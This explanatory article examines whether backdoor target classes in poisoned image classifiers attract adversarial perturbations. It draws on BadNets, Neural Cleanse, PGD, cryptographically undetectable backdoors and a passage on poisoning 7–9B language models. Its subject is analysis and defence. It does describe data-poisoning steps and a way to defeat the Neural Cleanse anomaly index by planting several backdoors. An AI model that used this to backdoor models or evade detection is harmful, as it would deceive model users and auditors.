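# Backdoor target classes as attractors for adversarial perturbations

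## Backdoors, adversarial perturbations and the distance to a class

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic are called weights, and training adjusts them until the network's labels agree with those in a training set. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into such a model. When the picture contains a secret pattern or alteration, called the trigger, the model returns a label that the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. The model classifies normally on clean inputs, which are pictures without the trigger.

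Neural networks also have a weakness that doesn't depend on tampering during training. Anyone who has the model can compute small changes to a picture that switch its label. Many researchers have found a link between this weakness and backdoors. In a backdoored model, small changes computed without knowing the trigger often lead to the target class, as if that class were an attractor. Several defences use this effect to search for backdoors, so its reliability matters in practice. But "attractor" covers at least four different observations, and distinguishing them requires some vocabulary.

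### How an attacker trains in a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the standard way to insert a backdoor without changing the network's architecture. The attacker copies some of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, gives them all the target label, adds them to the training set and trains as usual. This tampering with the data is called poisoning.

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues put a backdoor in an eight-layer network that classifies German traffic signs. The training set had 35,288 colour images of 43 kinds of sign, each 32 by 32 pixels. The trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner. They picked one of the 43 labels at random as the target, then stamped and relabelled images at a ratio of one in ten. The trained network assigned 97.40 percent of stamped test images to the target class. It classified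 96.51 percent of clean test images correctly, compared with 96.83 percent for a clean model, which is a model trained for the same task without poisoned data. The difference of about a third of a percentage point would give a customer who tests the network on ordinary pictures no reason to worry.

The figure of 97.40 percent is the attack success rate: the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that receive the target label. (Pictures that belong to the target class anyway would inflate it.)

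The stamped images show all sorts of signs, and apart from the label they have only the square in common. The easiest way for training to reduce the error on them is therefore to make the network respond to the square and let that response override everything else. Gu and colleagues found evidence of this in their own networks. In one that read handwritten digits, some filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger. In another that read American road signs, groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was in the picture. The backdoor also worked on a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, which the network labelled as a speed limit with 95 percent confidence.

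Gu and colleagues also trained an "all-to-all" backdoor, in which the trigger makes the model label each digit as the next one up. Such a model has no single target class, and most research on attractors does not cover it.

### Kinds of trigger

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, define a trigger as a function on inputs that meets two conditions: it changes an input by no more than a small distance, and the model then returns the target label with probability close to one. Four types come up again and again in the experiments:

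- A patch overwrites a few pixels with a fixed pattern, as in BadNets.
- A blended image mixes a faint second picture into the whole input. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), replace each input x by α·k + (1−α)·x, where k may be a Hello Kitty cartoon and α is as low as 0.02 in the poisoned training images.
- A warp shifts the existing pixels along a fixed, smooth field and adds no pattern of its own, as Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, proposed.
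- An input-dependent pattern differs from picture to picture. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a second network to draw it, and train the classifier to ignore a pattern that belongs to another picture.

The condition about distance fits some triggers better than others. A faint blend changes every pixel slightly, while a patch changes a few pixels a lot. For warps, Abad and colleagues concede that one cannot always state a distance within which the change is small. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes "semantic" triggers, which are features that some ordinary inputs already have, such as a rare colour of car. The attacker adds nothing to these inputs, so there is no change to measure. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) covers source-specific backdoors, whose triggers work only on pictures of one class.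 A shortcut that starts from one class could easily disappear in an average over all classes.

### The size of a change

Whether a perturbation is small depends on how its size is measured, and the three usual measures (norms) can rank the same perturbations differently. For example, a grey image might have four pixels with the values 100, 50, 200 and 30, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). One perturbation raises the last pixel by 60, and another raises all four by 20.

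| Perturbation | L1: sum of the changes | L2: root of the sum of squares | L-infinity: largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 60) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| (20, 20, 20, 20) | 80 | 40 | 20 |

By L1 the change to one pixel is the smaller of the two. By L2 and L-infinity it is the larger.

The same thing happens at full scale. Suppose the white square on the traffic sign covers a dark corner where every colour value is 55. It then changes 48 values (16 pixels in three colours) by 200 each, which gives an L1 norm of 9,600, an L2 norm of about 1,386 and an L-infinity norm of 200. A faint noise that shifts all 3,072 values of the image by 8 has an L1 norm of 24,576, an L2 norm of about 443 and an L-infinity norm of 8. A search that minimises L1 will therefore tend to produce patches, and a search with a tight L-infinity limit cannot produce this white square. Wang and colleagues use a simplified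 L1 measure. They describe a patch by a mask, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern replaces the original, and they add up these numbers. Their white square scores 16, one for each pixel it covers.

The distance from an input to a class is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest perturbation that moves the input into that class. A second distance, for a group of inputs, is the size of the smallest single perturbation that moves most of them into the class. It is usually larger because the same perturbation has to work on many inputs.

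### Computing a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed from the model, that changes the model's prediction. A targeted perturbation aims for one particular label, while an untargeted one succeeds if it produces any wrong label.

The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to harden them. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. In its usual L-infinity form it works as follows:

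1. Fix a limit ε, say 8 grey levels, and start from a random point within that limit of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α, say 2 levels, in that direction.
4. Project: if a pixel that began at 100 has reached 110, set it back to 108.
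5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

One round is x ← Π(x + α·sign(∇L)), where Π is the projection. A targeted attack instead computes the loss for the desired label and moves the pixels to lower it.

PGD searches for a high loss within a limit on the perturbation's size. It does not look for the smallest perturbation that reaches another class. If it reaches a class within 8 levels, the distance to that class is at most 8. If it fails, the class may be farther away or the search may have missed it. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were nearly the same. The end points were far apart, so two untargeted runs on one image may well finish in different classes.

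PGD computes a new perturbation for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single one that changes the prediction on most images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a vector v with norm at most ξ such that, for a random image x, the label of x + v differs from the label of x with probability at least 1 − δ. This definition is untargeted, but a targeted version would require v to send most images to one chosen label.

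That is very close to what a patch or a blended trigger does. Wang and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial attacks by arguing that an adversarial change works only on the image it was computed for. This is true of many PGD perturbations but not of universal perturbations, which also exist for clean networks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's distinction seems sounder. They note that the two attacks can have the same effect, but a backdoor requires the attacker to alter the model first.

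### Four claims in one word

When researchers call a target class an attractor, they may mean any of these four things, each of which calls for its own measurement.

| Claim | What to measure in the backdoored model | Baseline: other classes of the same model | Baseline: a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Size of the smallest perturbation into the target class | Size for every other class | Size for the same label |
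| Landing | Share of untargeted attacks that end in the target class | Share that ends in each other class | Share that ends in the same label |
| Sharing | Share of images that one perturbation sends to the target class | Share for an equally large perturbation aimed at each other class | Share for the same label |
| Resemblance | Likeness of the perturbation to the trigger | Likeness of perturbations aimed at other classes | Likeness of perturbations aimed at the same label |

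The target class can be the closest class on average and still not be where untargeted attacks end up. Suppose a model has five classes, with "plane" as the target, and the other four form two pairs of look-alikes, cat with dog and ship with truck. Each image in these four classes lies at distance 2 from its look-alike class, 3 from "plane" and 6 from the remaining two classes. The average distance to "plane" is then 3, while the average distance to "dog" from the other three non-target classes is (2 + 6 + 6)/3, or about 4.7. But an untargeted attack that takes the shortest path to another class will move each of these images to its look-alike class, and none to "plane".

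Something like this may explain a result from Abad and colleagues. They put a patch backdoor into a ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With a limit of 8 levels, PGD aimed at the backdoor's target class reached it from 98 percent of images. But that class was among the labels that untargeted PGD reached least often. The 98 percent does not by itself show that the target class is unusually close, because the paper's main text gives no comparable figure for attacks aimed at the other nine labels or for attacks on a clean model.

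A backdoor can be designed to put most images close to the target class without any one perturbation that sends most of them there. In Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack, each image has its own pattern, which sends it to the target class almost every time, so most images are no farther from that class than the size of their pattern. But when the researchers put one image's pattern on another, the classifier still gave the right label in 88 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. A shared perturbation, however, does imply closeness. If one perturbation of size 10 sends most images to the target class, then each of those images lies within 10 of it. The existence of a trigger doesn't show whether the other classes are farther away.

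Adversarial perturbations can tend toward the target class without resembling the trigger, since a network may respond to many patterns besides the one its attacker intended. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020), constructed alternative triggers whose success rates matched or exceeded that of the original. The choice of norm can also rule out resemblance in advance. PGD with a limit of 8 pixel levels, for example, cannot produce a clearly visible patch. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) compared several trigger types under this limit and found that the perturbations shared internal features with the trigger mainly when the trigger was subtle, such as a warp.

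### Why each claim needs two baselines

Comparing the target class with the other classes of the same model helps distinguish a backdoor effect from general fragility, since a network that is vulnerable to every targeted attack will also be vulnerable to one aimed at the target class. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* reports that around 5 percent of untargeted attacks on some of its CIFAR-100 models ended in the target class, but certain other classes in the same models received similar shares. The 5 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor effect, even though an even spread over the 99 wrong labels would give only about 1 percent.

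Comparing with a clean model guards against a different error, because some labels are easy to reach without any poisoning. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal perturbations made a clean network assign most images to a few "dominant" labels, and an attacker might happen to choose one of these as the target. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Niu, Sun and colleagues found that untargeted attacks on their clean model spread almost evenly over the wrong labels, while more than 40 percent of those on the backdoored model ended in the target class.

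Linking a short distance to the backdoor requires comparing the target class with the other classes and the backdoored model with a clean one. For example, the target class of a backdoored model might lie at distance 3 and the other classes at 6. If the distances in the clean model are also 3 and 6, the backdoor didn't change them. If they are 5 and 10, poisoning has reduced every distance by the same proportion, which is a change in the robustness of the whole model. Only a result such as 6 and 6 in the clean model would link the short distance to the backdoor. Even that result should be checked against several clean models, because two training runs on identical data rarely give identical distances.

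## What theory says about the distance to the target class

### The trigger-size inequality

A working trigger puts a ceiling on the distance to the target class. Suppose that a trigger of size |T| sends every input to the target class t, and let δ(t) be the size of the smallest single perturbation that does the same. The trigger is one of the candidates for this minimum, so the minimum cannot be larger than the trigger:

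δ(t) ≤ |T|

Wang and colleagues stated this inequality when they proposed their defence. It needs no assumption about the network, the data or how the attacker installed the backdoor. It applies to each input separately, so if a trigger sometimes fails, the inequality still holds for the inputs on which the trigger succeeds. For the white square on the traffic signs, the inequality means that some mask of size 16 or less sends at least 97.40 percent of the test images to the target class.

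But the upper bound can be too high to be informative. Replacing all 1,024 pixels of a traffic-sign image with an image of a stop sign makes a clean model return "stop". This replacement meets the definition of a trigger of size 1,024 for "stop", and every other class has such a trigger too.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a second claim: |T| is far smaller than δ(i) for every other class i. They reason that an attacker will keep the trigger small to avoid detection, and that it should "intuitively" be much smaller than the change needed to reach a label without a backdoor. This doesn't follow from the first inequality, and it rests on a guess about attackers and a guess about data, either of which can be wrong. An attacker may prefer a large but faint trigger. A blend that replaces a tenth of every pixel scores about 102 by the mask measure, more than six times the white square's score.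 The other classes may also be closer than the claim assumes. A trigger of size 16 satisfies the first inequality whether they lie at 60 or at 12, but it satisfies the second only if they lie at 60.

The trigger's size isn't a lower bound on δ(t) either. If the network learned to respond to just one quarter of the white square, δ(t) would be about 4. The target class could then be the closest class even if the attacker's full trigger were larger than the distance to some other classes.

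Wang and colleagues concede that a poorly trained trigger may not work on all classes, and that an attacker may deliberately restrict it to some. The inequality then covers only the distance from the classes where the trigger works. A defender also has to reason in the opposite direction, inferring a backdoor from an unusually small δ(t). That inference is safe only if nothing else makes δ(t) that small.

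### A linear example

A linear classifier shows how poisoning can make the second claim true. It scores each class by a weighted sum of the input's coordinates and returns the class with the highest score. In this example, an input of class s scores 4 higher for s than for t, and the weights of t minus those of s form a vector of length 2. A step of length r along this vector raises the score of t relative to s by 2r, the most any step of that length can, so the distance to t is 4/2 = 2. A third class u also trails s by 4, and its weights minus those of s form a vector of length 2 at right angles to the first, so the distance to u is also 2.

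Now suppose the attacker picks a trigger that changes one coordinate that is zero in every clean image, and training on the stamped images gives t an extra weight of 10 on that coordinate. The scores of clean images don't change, but the weight difference between t and s now has length √(2² + 10²) = √104, about 10.2, so the distance to t falls to 4/√104, about 0.39. The shortest path follows the new weight difference, so its component along the trigger coordinate is 10/√104, about 98 percent, of its length. The distance to u stays at 2.0 because the poisoning didn't change the weights of u or s.

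The distance to the target class is therefore clearly shorter than both the distance to the other class and the corresponding distance in the clean model, and the perturbation resembles the trigger. If the attacker trained with a trigger that raises the coordinate by 1, the inequality guarantees only that the distance is at most 1, and the actual distance is well below that.

The example depends on the poisoning having no effect on the difference between the scores of s and u. Suppose instead that all the stamped images came from class s, and that training gave t a weight of +5 and s a weight of −5 on the trigger coordinate. The distance to t is still 0.39, but moving along that coordinate now also raises u's score relative to s's. A step of 4/√29, about 0.74, makes the scores of u and s equal, though t then scores higher than both. The shortest step that makes u tie for the highest score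 has a length of about 1.0, half the earlier distance to u. Poisoning with images from a single class can therefore bring uninvolved classes closer, although not as close as the target.

The choice of norm matters even more. In a linear model, the L2 distance is the score gap divided by the length of the weight difference. For L-infinity, the gap is divided by the sum of the absolute values of the difference's entries, and for L1, by the largest of those values. Suppose the clean weight difference has length 2 and is spread evenly over 3,072 colour values, about 0.036 on each, and the trigger again has its own coordinate.

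| Norm | Distance to t in the clean model | Distance to t after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 111 | 0.40 |
| L2 | 2.0 | 0.39 |
| L-infinity | 0.0361 | 0.0331 |

The backdoor brings the target class hundreds of times closer in L1 distance but only 8 percent closer in L-infinity distance, so an attack with an L-infinity limit would hardly benefit from it. If the trigger were instead a faint pattern over the whole picture, with the same extra weight of length 10 spread evenly over all 3,072 values and at right angles to the clean weights, the L-infinity distance would drop to about 0.007. A search is most likely to show the effect when its norm suits the type of trigger, but a defender doesn't know that type in advance.

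### How much of a perturbation lies along the trigger

The 98 percent in the example comes from a convenient choice of numbers. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) proved a more general statement about linear models in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. It concerns how much of an untargeted adversarial perturbation r on a poisoned classifier with K classes lies along the trigger.

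Their trigger adds a fixed pattern P to the image. They assume that the classifier separates the original training images perfectly, with a margin τ large enough that a small change to the weights does not alter any label. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, the longer journal version, repeats the theorem and specifies that the model is a logistic regression, the clean images lie in a lower-dimensional subspace of the input space, the attacker stamps ℓ images from one class, and the perturbation has a limited size.

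Write r_P for the projection of r on the direction of P, and c for √2 − 1, about 0.414. The theorem then says:

|r_P| / |r| ≥ c·ℓ|P|² / √( c²ℓ²|P|⁴ + (ℓ|P|² + √2·K/(e^τ + K))² )

The bound rises with a larger margin, which shrinks the last term, and with more poisoned images or a stronger trigger. With ten classes, τ = 4 and ℓ|P|² = 1, it is about 0.32. If the last term vanishes, the rest simplifies to c/√(c² + 1), or about 0.383, so the formula as printed cannot guarantee a larger share.

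The bound is too weak to support the conclusion by Mu and colleagues that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger. A share of 0.383 corresponds to an angle of 67.5 degrees between the two, with about 85 percent of the perturbation's squared length in other directions. The bound also concerns only the size of the projection, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether the perturbation points in the same direction as the trigger or the opposite one.

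A share of 0.38 would still be far above chance, since a random direction in 3,072 dimensions has an average share of only about 0.014 along any given pattern. The true share can also be much higher than the guaranteed one, as in the example above. The theorem supports a definite lean towards the trigger in a linear model, for triggers that add a fixed pattern.

The theorem has no bearing on how close the target class is, because the ratio stays the same whether r is long or short. It also does not cover deep networks, or triggers that no linear rule can separate from clean images. For deep networks, Mu and colleagues conjecture that training creates neurons that respond to the trigger, and that adversarial attacks tend to activate the same neurons because those neurons strongly influence the output. Support for this conjecture has to come from their experiments.

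### Short paths that no efficient search finds

A short path to the target class is useful to a defender only if a search can find it. The model alone determines whether the path exists, but finding it also depends on the search method and the computing time available. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to build backdoors for which a short path exists but cannot be found in a feasible amount of computing time.

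They define a backdoor more abstractly than usual, as a pair of algorithms. The first returns a classifier and a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input by at most a distance γ so that the classifier's label flips. There are only two labels, so the target class is the other one or, in one version, whichever label the attacker requests.

A warm-up construction shows why a search can fail. The attacker divides the input's coordinates into n groups and chooses a secret string of n bits, one for each group. An added part of the network checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even, and compares the result with the group's secret bit. If all n results match, the network ignores its normal output and returns a label encoded in the sign of one reserved coordinate. For a randomly chosen secret, any given input passes this check with probability 2⁻ⁿ.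 But the attacker can give any input either label by changing at most n + 1 coordinates, flipping at most one sign in each group and, if necessary, the sign of the reserved coordinate.

The gradient would not help PGD here, because correcting one group has no effect on the output until all the other groups match too. But a person examining the network's weights could read the secret string directly from them.

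To close that gap, Goldwasser and colleagues replaced the check with a digital signature. A signature scheme has a secret key for producing signatures and a public key for checking them, and the network contains only the public key. The network treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, it returns the attacker's label. Otherwise it returns the original classifier's output.

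Suppose such a model read a 512-bit signature from the lowest bits of 512 colour values in a small picture, and the desired label from the lowest bit of one more. The attacker would have to change at most 513 values by one grey level each. The change would have an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of at most about 22.6, compared with 200 and about 1,386 for the white square on a dark corner. By these measures, the attacker's label would be extremely close to every picture.

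Without the secret key, however, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even with access to all the weights. ("Efficient" means that the computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the key. An unlimited search could try every signature.) This assumes that unforgeable signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does. Any adversarial example that an efficient search finds without the key is therefore also an adversarial example for the original model. Such a search can never find a path shorter than the true distance in the original model, although the backdoored model has a far shorter one.

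The signature depends on the picture, so no single perturbation activates the backdoor for all inputs. Even a collection of successful examples doesn't help an observer make new ones, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. This guarantee is comparative, because the model may also have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find. An inspector may notice the signature-checking circuit in the weights and so learn that the model has a backdoor, but would still be unable to find a perturbation that activates it.

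### When the tampering itself is invisible

A second construction hides the tampering from someone who has the complete model. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, whose hidden units each compute cos(2π(g·x + b)) for a random vector g and a random shift b. Training adjusts only the weights of the final sum, and the sign of that sum gives the label. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, not the training algorithm or the data. The vectors g look random, but their dot product with a secret vector k is always very close to a whole number plus one half.

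Adding k to an input therefore shifts the argument of every cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π. Each hidden unit changes sign, so the sum does too, and the label flips for every input whose sum was not too close to zero. k is a universal perturbation, but it swaps the two classes instead of sending every input to one class, as an attractor would. It is also easy to steal, because subtracting an original picture from its altered copy reveals k.

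If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish these networks from clean ones. The same assumption rules out any attractor effect that a defender could measure efficiently against a clean baseline. For example, if PGD reliably found shorter perturbations in the backdoored networks than in clean ones, comparing the lengths would be an efficient test.

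The theorem doesn't show, however, that the short paths are hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that k changes at most d^(1/c) of the d coordinates and has an L2 norm of 2·d^(1/(2c)), for any constant c. With d = 250,000 and c = 2, that would be 500 coordinates and a norm of about 45. They contrast this with natural adversarial perturbations, which they put at roughly √d, or 500 here. But Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the earlier analysis didn't cover what an attacker without the key could achieve. Although the lattice-based construction hides the tampering, such an attacker can efficiently find smaller perturbations than the owner of the key can.

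Bogdanov and colleagues suggest measuring the difference by "backdoor strength", which compares the best result an efficient outsider can get with the result the key gives. A value above 1 means the key's owner can get a result that nobody else can efficiently obtain. With unlimited computing time, the value could never exceed 1, because the outsider would find the key's perturbation by exhaustive search.

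They then built networks with a provably very large backdoor strength, in which even a test with unlimited computing time has only a small chance of detecting the tampering. But these backdoors are the opposite of attractors. The key turns an input into a distant one with almost the same output, whereas a trigger makes a small change to the input that completely changes the output. The signature construction is still the clearer example of a small perturbation that changes the output but that outsiders can't find.

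Several later results use obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code reveals little more than its behaviour. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectability to inspectors who have the full weights of larger networks. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the method is far from practical and that even its honest networks must contain obfuscated circuits. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a defender who only has to recognise a randomly chosen trigger when it arrives. They showed that this defence is efficient for any efficiently learnable class of functions but, given suitable obfuscation, not for small circuits in general. Recognising a trigger that is already in the input can therefore be hard, as can finding one from scratch.

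A defender can sometimes block a short path without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a model that averages its output over random noise added to the input. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's perturbation, the original and altered inputs get nearly the same average, so the backdoor stops working. The model loses accuracy as the noise grows. The defender also needs an upper limit on the trigger's size, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

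### Backdoors that come from poisoned data

These cryptographic constructions require control over the model's weights or its random numbers, whereas the attackers in most attractor experiments only poison the training data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this difference matters.

Suppose that the labels of the poisoned examples are the only source of information during training about the rule that decides whether an input contains a trigger. If training succeeds, the backdoor activates only on triggered inputs, so the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. This result does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret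 key, because the inputs themselves then carry information about the rule.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers, and a secret set of weights determined which sequences were triggers. In one version the secret was a single position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other sequences with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defender's models with an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.93. In the other version the secret involved all 16 positions, and accuracy stayed at about 0.50 for both sides, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

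The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, but a defender with only clean images and a suspect model has none. It shows that the rule is learnable, but not that PGD or any other search would find a trigger from clean inputs. Kaneko says that access to the weights does not by itself provide representative triggers, and an attacker can make them rare or obscure.

One experiment used Piccolo, a trigger inversion method for text that searches by optimisation for a pattern that could be the trigger. The backdoor fired only when the input contained all of k secret strings. With one or two strings, examples obtained with Piccolo's help were as useful to the defender as correctly labelled ones. With three to eight, the defender generally needed the next larger sample size tested, about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed within the limit of 10,000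 examples. Text has no direct counterpart to distances between images, but the result suggests that poisoned backdoors can range from easy to very hard to find, even without cryptography.

For methods that follow gradients, the width of the region of working triggers may matter as much as the distance to the target class. *Gradient Shaping* (2023) proposes that trigger inversion works better when a trigger still functions after larger distortions, since a wider region gives the search a gradient to follow. A neural network is a continuous function, so this region always has some width, but it can be narrow. Two backdoored models with triggers of the same size could therefore have target classes at the same true distance, while a gradient search might find a small perturbation that reaches the target class in only one of them.

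## Searching for the smallest perturbation into each class

A defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger can run an optimiser to look for a substitute, the smallest pattern that makes the model assign clean pictures to a given class. Researchers call this trigger inversion because its usual purpose is to reconstruct the trigger the attacker planted. The size of the resulting pattern is also an estimate of the distance from those pictures to that class.

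The trigger-size inequality gives an upper bound on this distance for the target class, but the defender doesn't know the bound's value. The defender also can't tell whether a size of 16 pixels is unusually small without some idea of what is normal for the model. The defender therefore repeats the search for every class and checks whether one of them is much closer than the rest.

### One search for each class

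Wang and colleagues built Neural Cleanse around this comparison. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which determines how far the pattern replaces the picture. At each pixel, a picture x then becomes

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

For example, an original value of 100, a pattern value of 200 and a mask value of 0.25 give 125. An ordinary patch has only zeros and ones in its mask, but the search allows values in between because gradient methods need quantities they can change by small amounts.

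For a class t, the optimiser looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean pictures. The loss ℓ is small when the network f confidently gives x′ the label t. The penalty |m| is the sum of the mask values, which is 16 for the white square on the traffic signs. The weight λ determines how much success the search will trade for a smaller mask. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ automatically during the search so that more than 99 percent of the pictures reached t. Without a common success rate, the sizes would not be comparable: a pattern of size 15 that works on 70 percent of pictures doesn't show that its class is closer than one with a pattern of size 20 that works on 99 percent.

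The defender needs the network's weights, to compute gradients, and some correctly labelled clean pictures. Wang and colleagues mostly used the training images, but got similar results with half of the test images. The running time grows with the number of classes. On a network that recognises 1,283 faces, each search took 14.6 seconds on average and the whole series took 5.2 hours. Most of that time went into fine-tuning patterns whose ranking had already settled, so Wang and colleagues also tried a faster version that stopped the searches early, then finished them only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones. This took 1.3 hours and gave nearly the same anomaly index, 3.92 instead of 3.91.

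### The anomaly index

The anomaly index measures how unusual a class's size is. It is the gap between that size and the median size over all classes, divided by the median absolute deviation, which is the median of these gaps over all classes. Before dividing, Wang and colleagues multiply the deviation by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal curve. They flag a class if its index is above 2 and its size is below the median.

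A run on a backdoored traffic-sign network gave a median size of 64.47 over the 43 classes and a deviation of 13.24, with the constant included. Class 33 had a size of 16.12, so its index was

(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65

In this network, the threshold of 2 corresponds to a size of about 38. Class 33 was the only one below it.

The index depends on how much a class stands out from the others, and only indirectly on how close it is. If the other classes had varied twice as much around the same median, the same size of 16.12 would have given an index of 1.83, and the defender would have missed the backdoor. Because no size can be less than zero, no class in this network could have an index above 64.47/13.24, or 4.87, however close it was.

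An attacker can keep the index from detecting backdoors by putting several in one model, without weakening any of the shortcuts. Suppose the smallest perturbations into nine clean classes have sizes from 50 to 90 in steps of 5, and the one into a single target class has a size of 15. The target's index is then 2.8. If the attacker also backdoors the classes at 50, 55 and 60, reducing their sizes to 15, the median stays at 67.5 but the scaled deviation rises from 18.5 to 29.7. The index of all four targets is then 1.8, so the defender flags none of them.

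Wang and colleagues found that on traffic signs, the outlier test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets, even though the target classes were as close as before. Reaching any target class still took a smaller perturbation than reaching any other class, and the recovered patterns still looked like the triggers.

### Results on six backdoored networks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six networks. They poisoned four of them with the BadNets attack, using a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1 percent of the image. One of these four classifies handwritten digits (MNIST), one classifies traffic signs (GTSRB) and two recognise faces (YouTube Face, with 1,283 people, and PubFig, with 65). The other two networks, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, recognise the faces of 2,622 people. They came from the inventors of the Trojan Attack,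 in which the attacker computes a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons and then links those neurons to the target class.

All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts were all below 2. The two Trojan networks share a single clean counterpart. In every backdoored network, the perturbation into the target class was the smallest, as Wang and colleagues stress in their presentation.

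The clean networks show that a class doesn't usually stand out this much without poisoning. They don't show how far the target label was from the other classes before the attack, because the comparison uses that label's index, not its perturbation size. But the target labels in the four BadNets networks were chosen at random, which largely compensates for the missing measurement. If poisoning had no effect on distances, the chance of all four being the closest class would be one in 10 × 43 × 1,283 × 65, or about one in 36 million. This is strong evidence that, for this kind of trigger, the backdoor brought the target class closer relative to the others.

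The method also flagged 23 classes without a backdoor on YouTube Face and one on Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues say that these classes really are more vulnerable than the rest. That may be true, but the threshold also affects how many classes are flagged. If perturbation sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3 percent of them, or 29 of YouTube Face's 1,283 classes, would fall more than two standard deviations below the mean. The sizes evidently don't follow one exactly, since the clean YouTube Face network had no class beyond the threshold. With only one backdoored and one clean network, it is impossible to tell whether poisoning also reduced the perturbation needed to reach some uninvolved classes or whether the two training runs just differed.

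For the same reason, the probabilities that Wang and colleagues attach to the index deserve some caution. They take a value above 3 to mean that the model is infected with a probability of more than 99.7 percent. But this figure is based on how rarely a normal variable falls that far from its mean, not on how likely a class with such a value is to have a backdoor. It also doesn't account for how many classes the defender has tested.

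Larger triggers were harder to detect. On traffic signs, the target class could no longer be told apart from the others once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels. The limit was 18 percent of the picture on handwritten digits but 39 percent on YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger changes needed to reach an ordinary class when there are more labels. On traffic signs, they could still detect a square of 12 by 12 pixels, which covers 144 pixels, more than twice the median distance of 64.47 in the run above. If the other classes in that network were at similar distances, the search must have found a pattern much smaller than the trigger. Detection can therefore succeed even when the attacker doesn't follow the advice to keep the trigger small.

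### Recovered triggers and original triggers

The recovered patterns worked at least as well as the originals, with success rates above 97.5 percent on all six networks, as expected because the search optimised them for success. They differed more from the originals in size and in their effect inside the network.

Wang and colleagues examined the second-to-last layer. They measured how strongly the neurons most relevant to the backdoor responded to pictures with each trigger. They then listed the 1 percent of neurons most important for each trigger. To calculate the overlap, they divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one, so identical lists would have an overlap of 1.

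| Network | Size of original trigger | Size of recovered trigger | Neuron response to recovered trigger, relative to original | Overlap of the neuron lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.0 | 89% | 0.81 |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.7 | 89% | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 86% | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171 | 74% | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311 | 47% | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574 | 50% | 0.12 |

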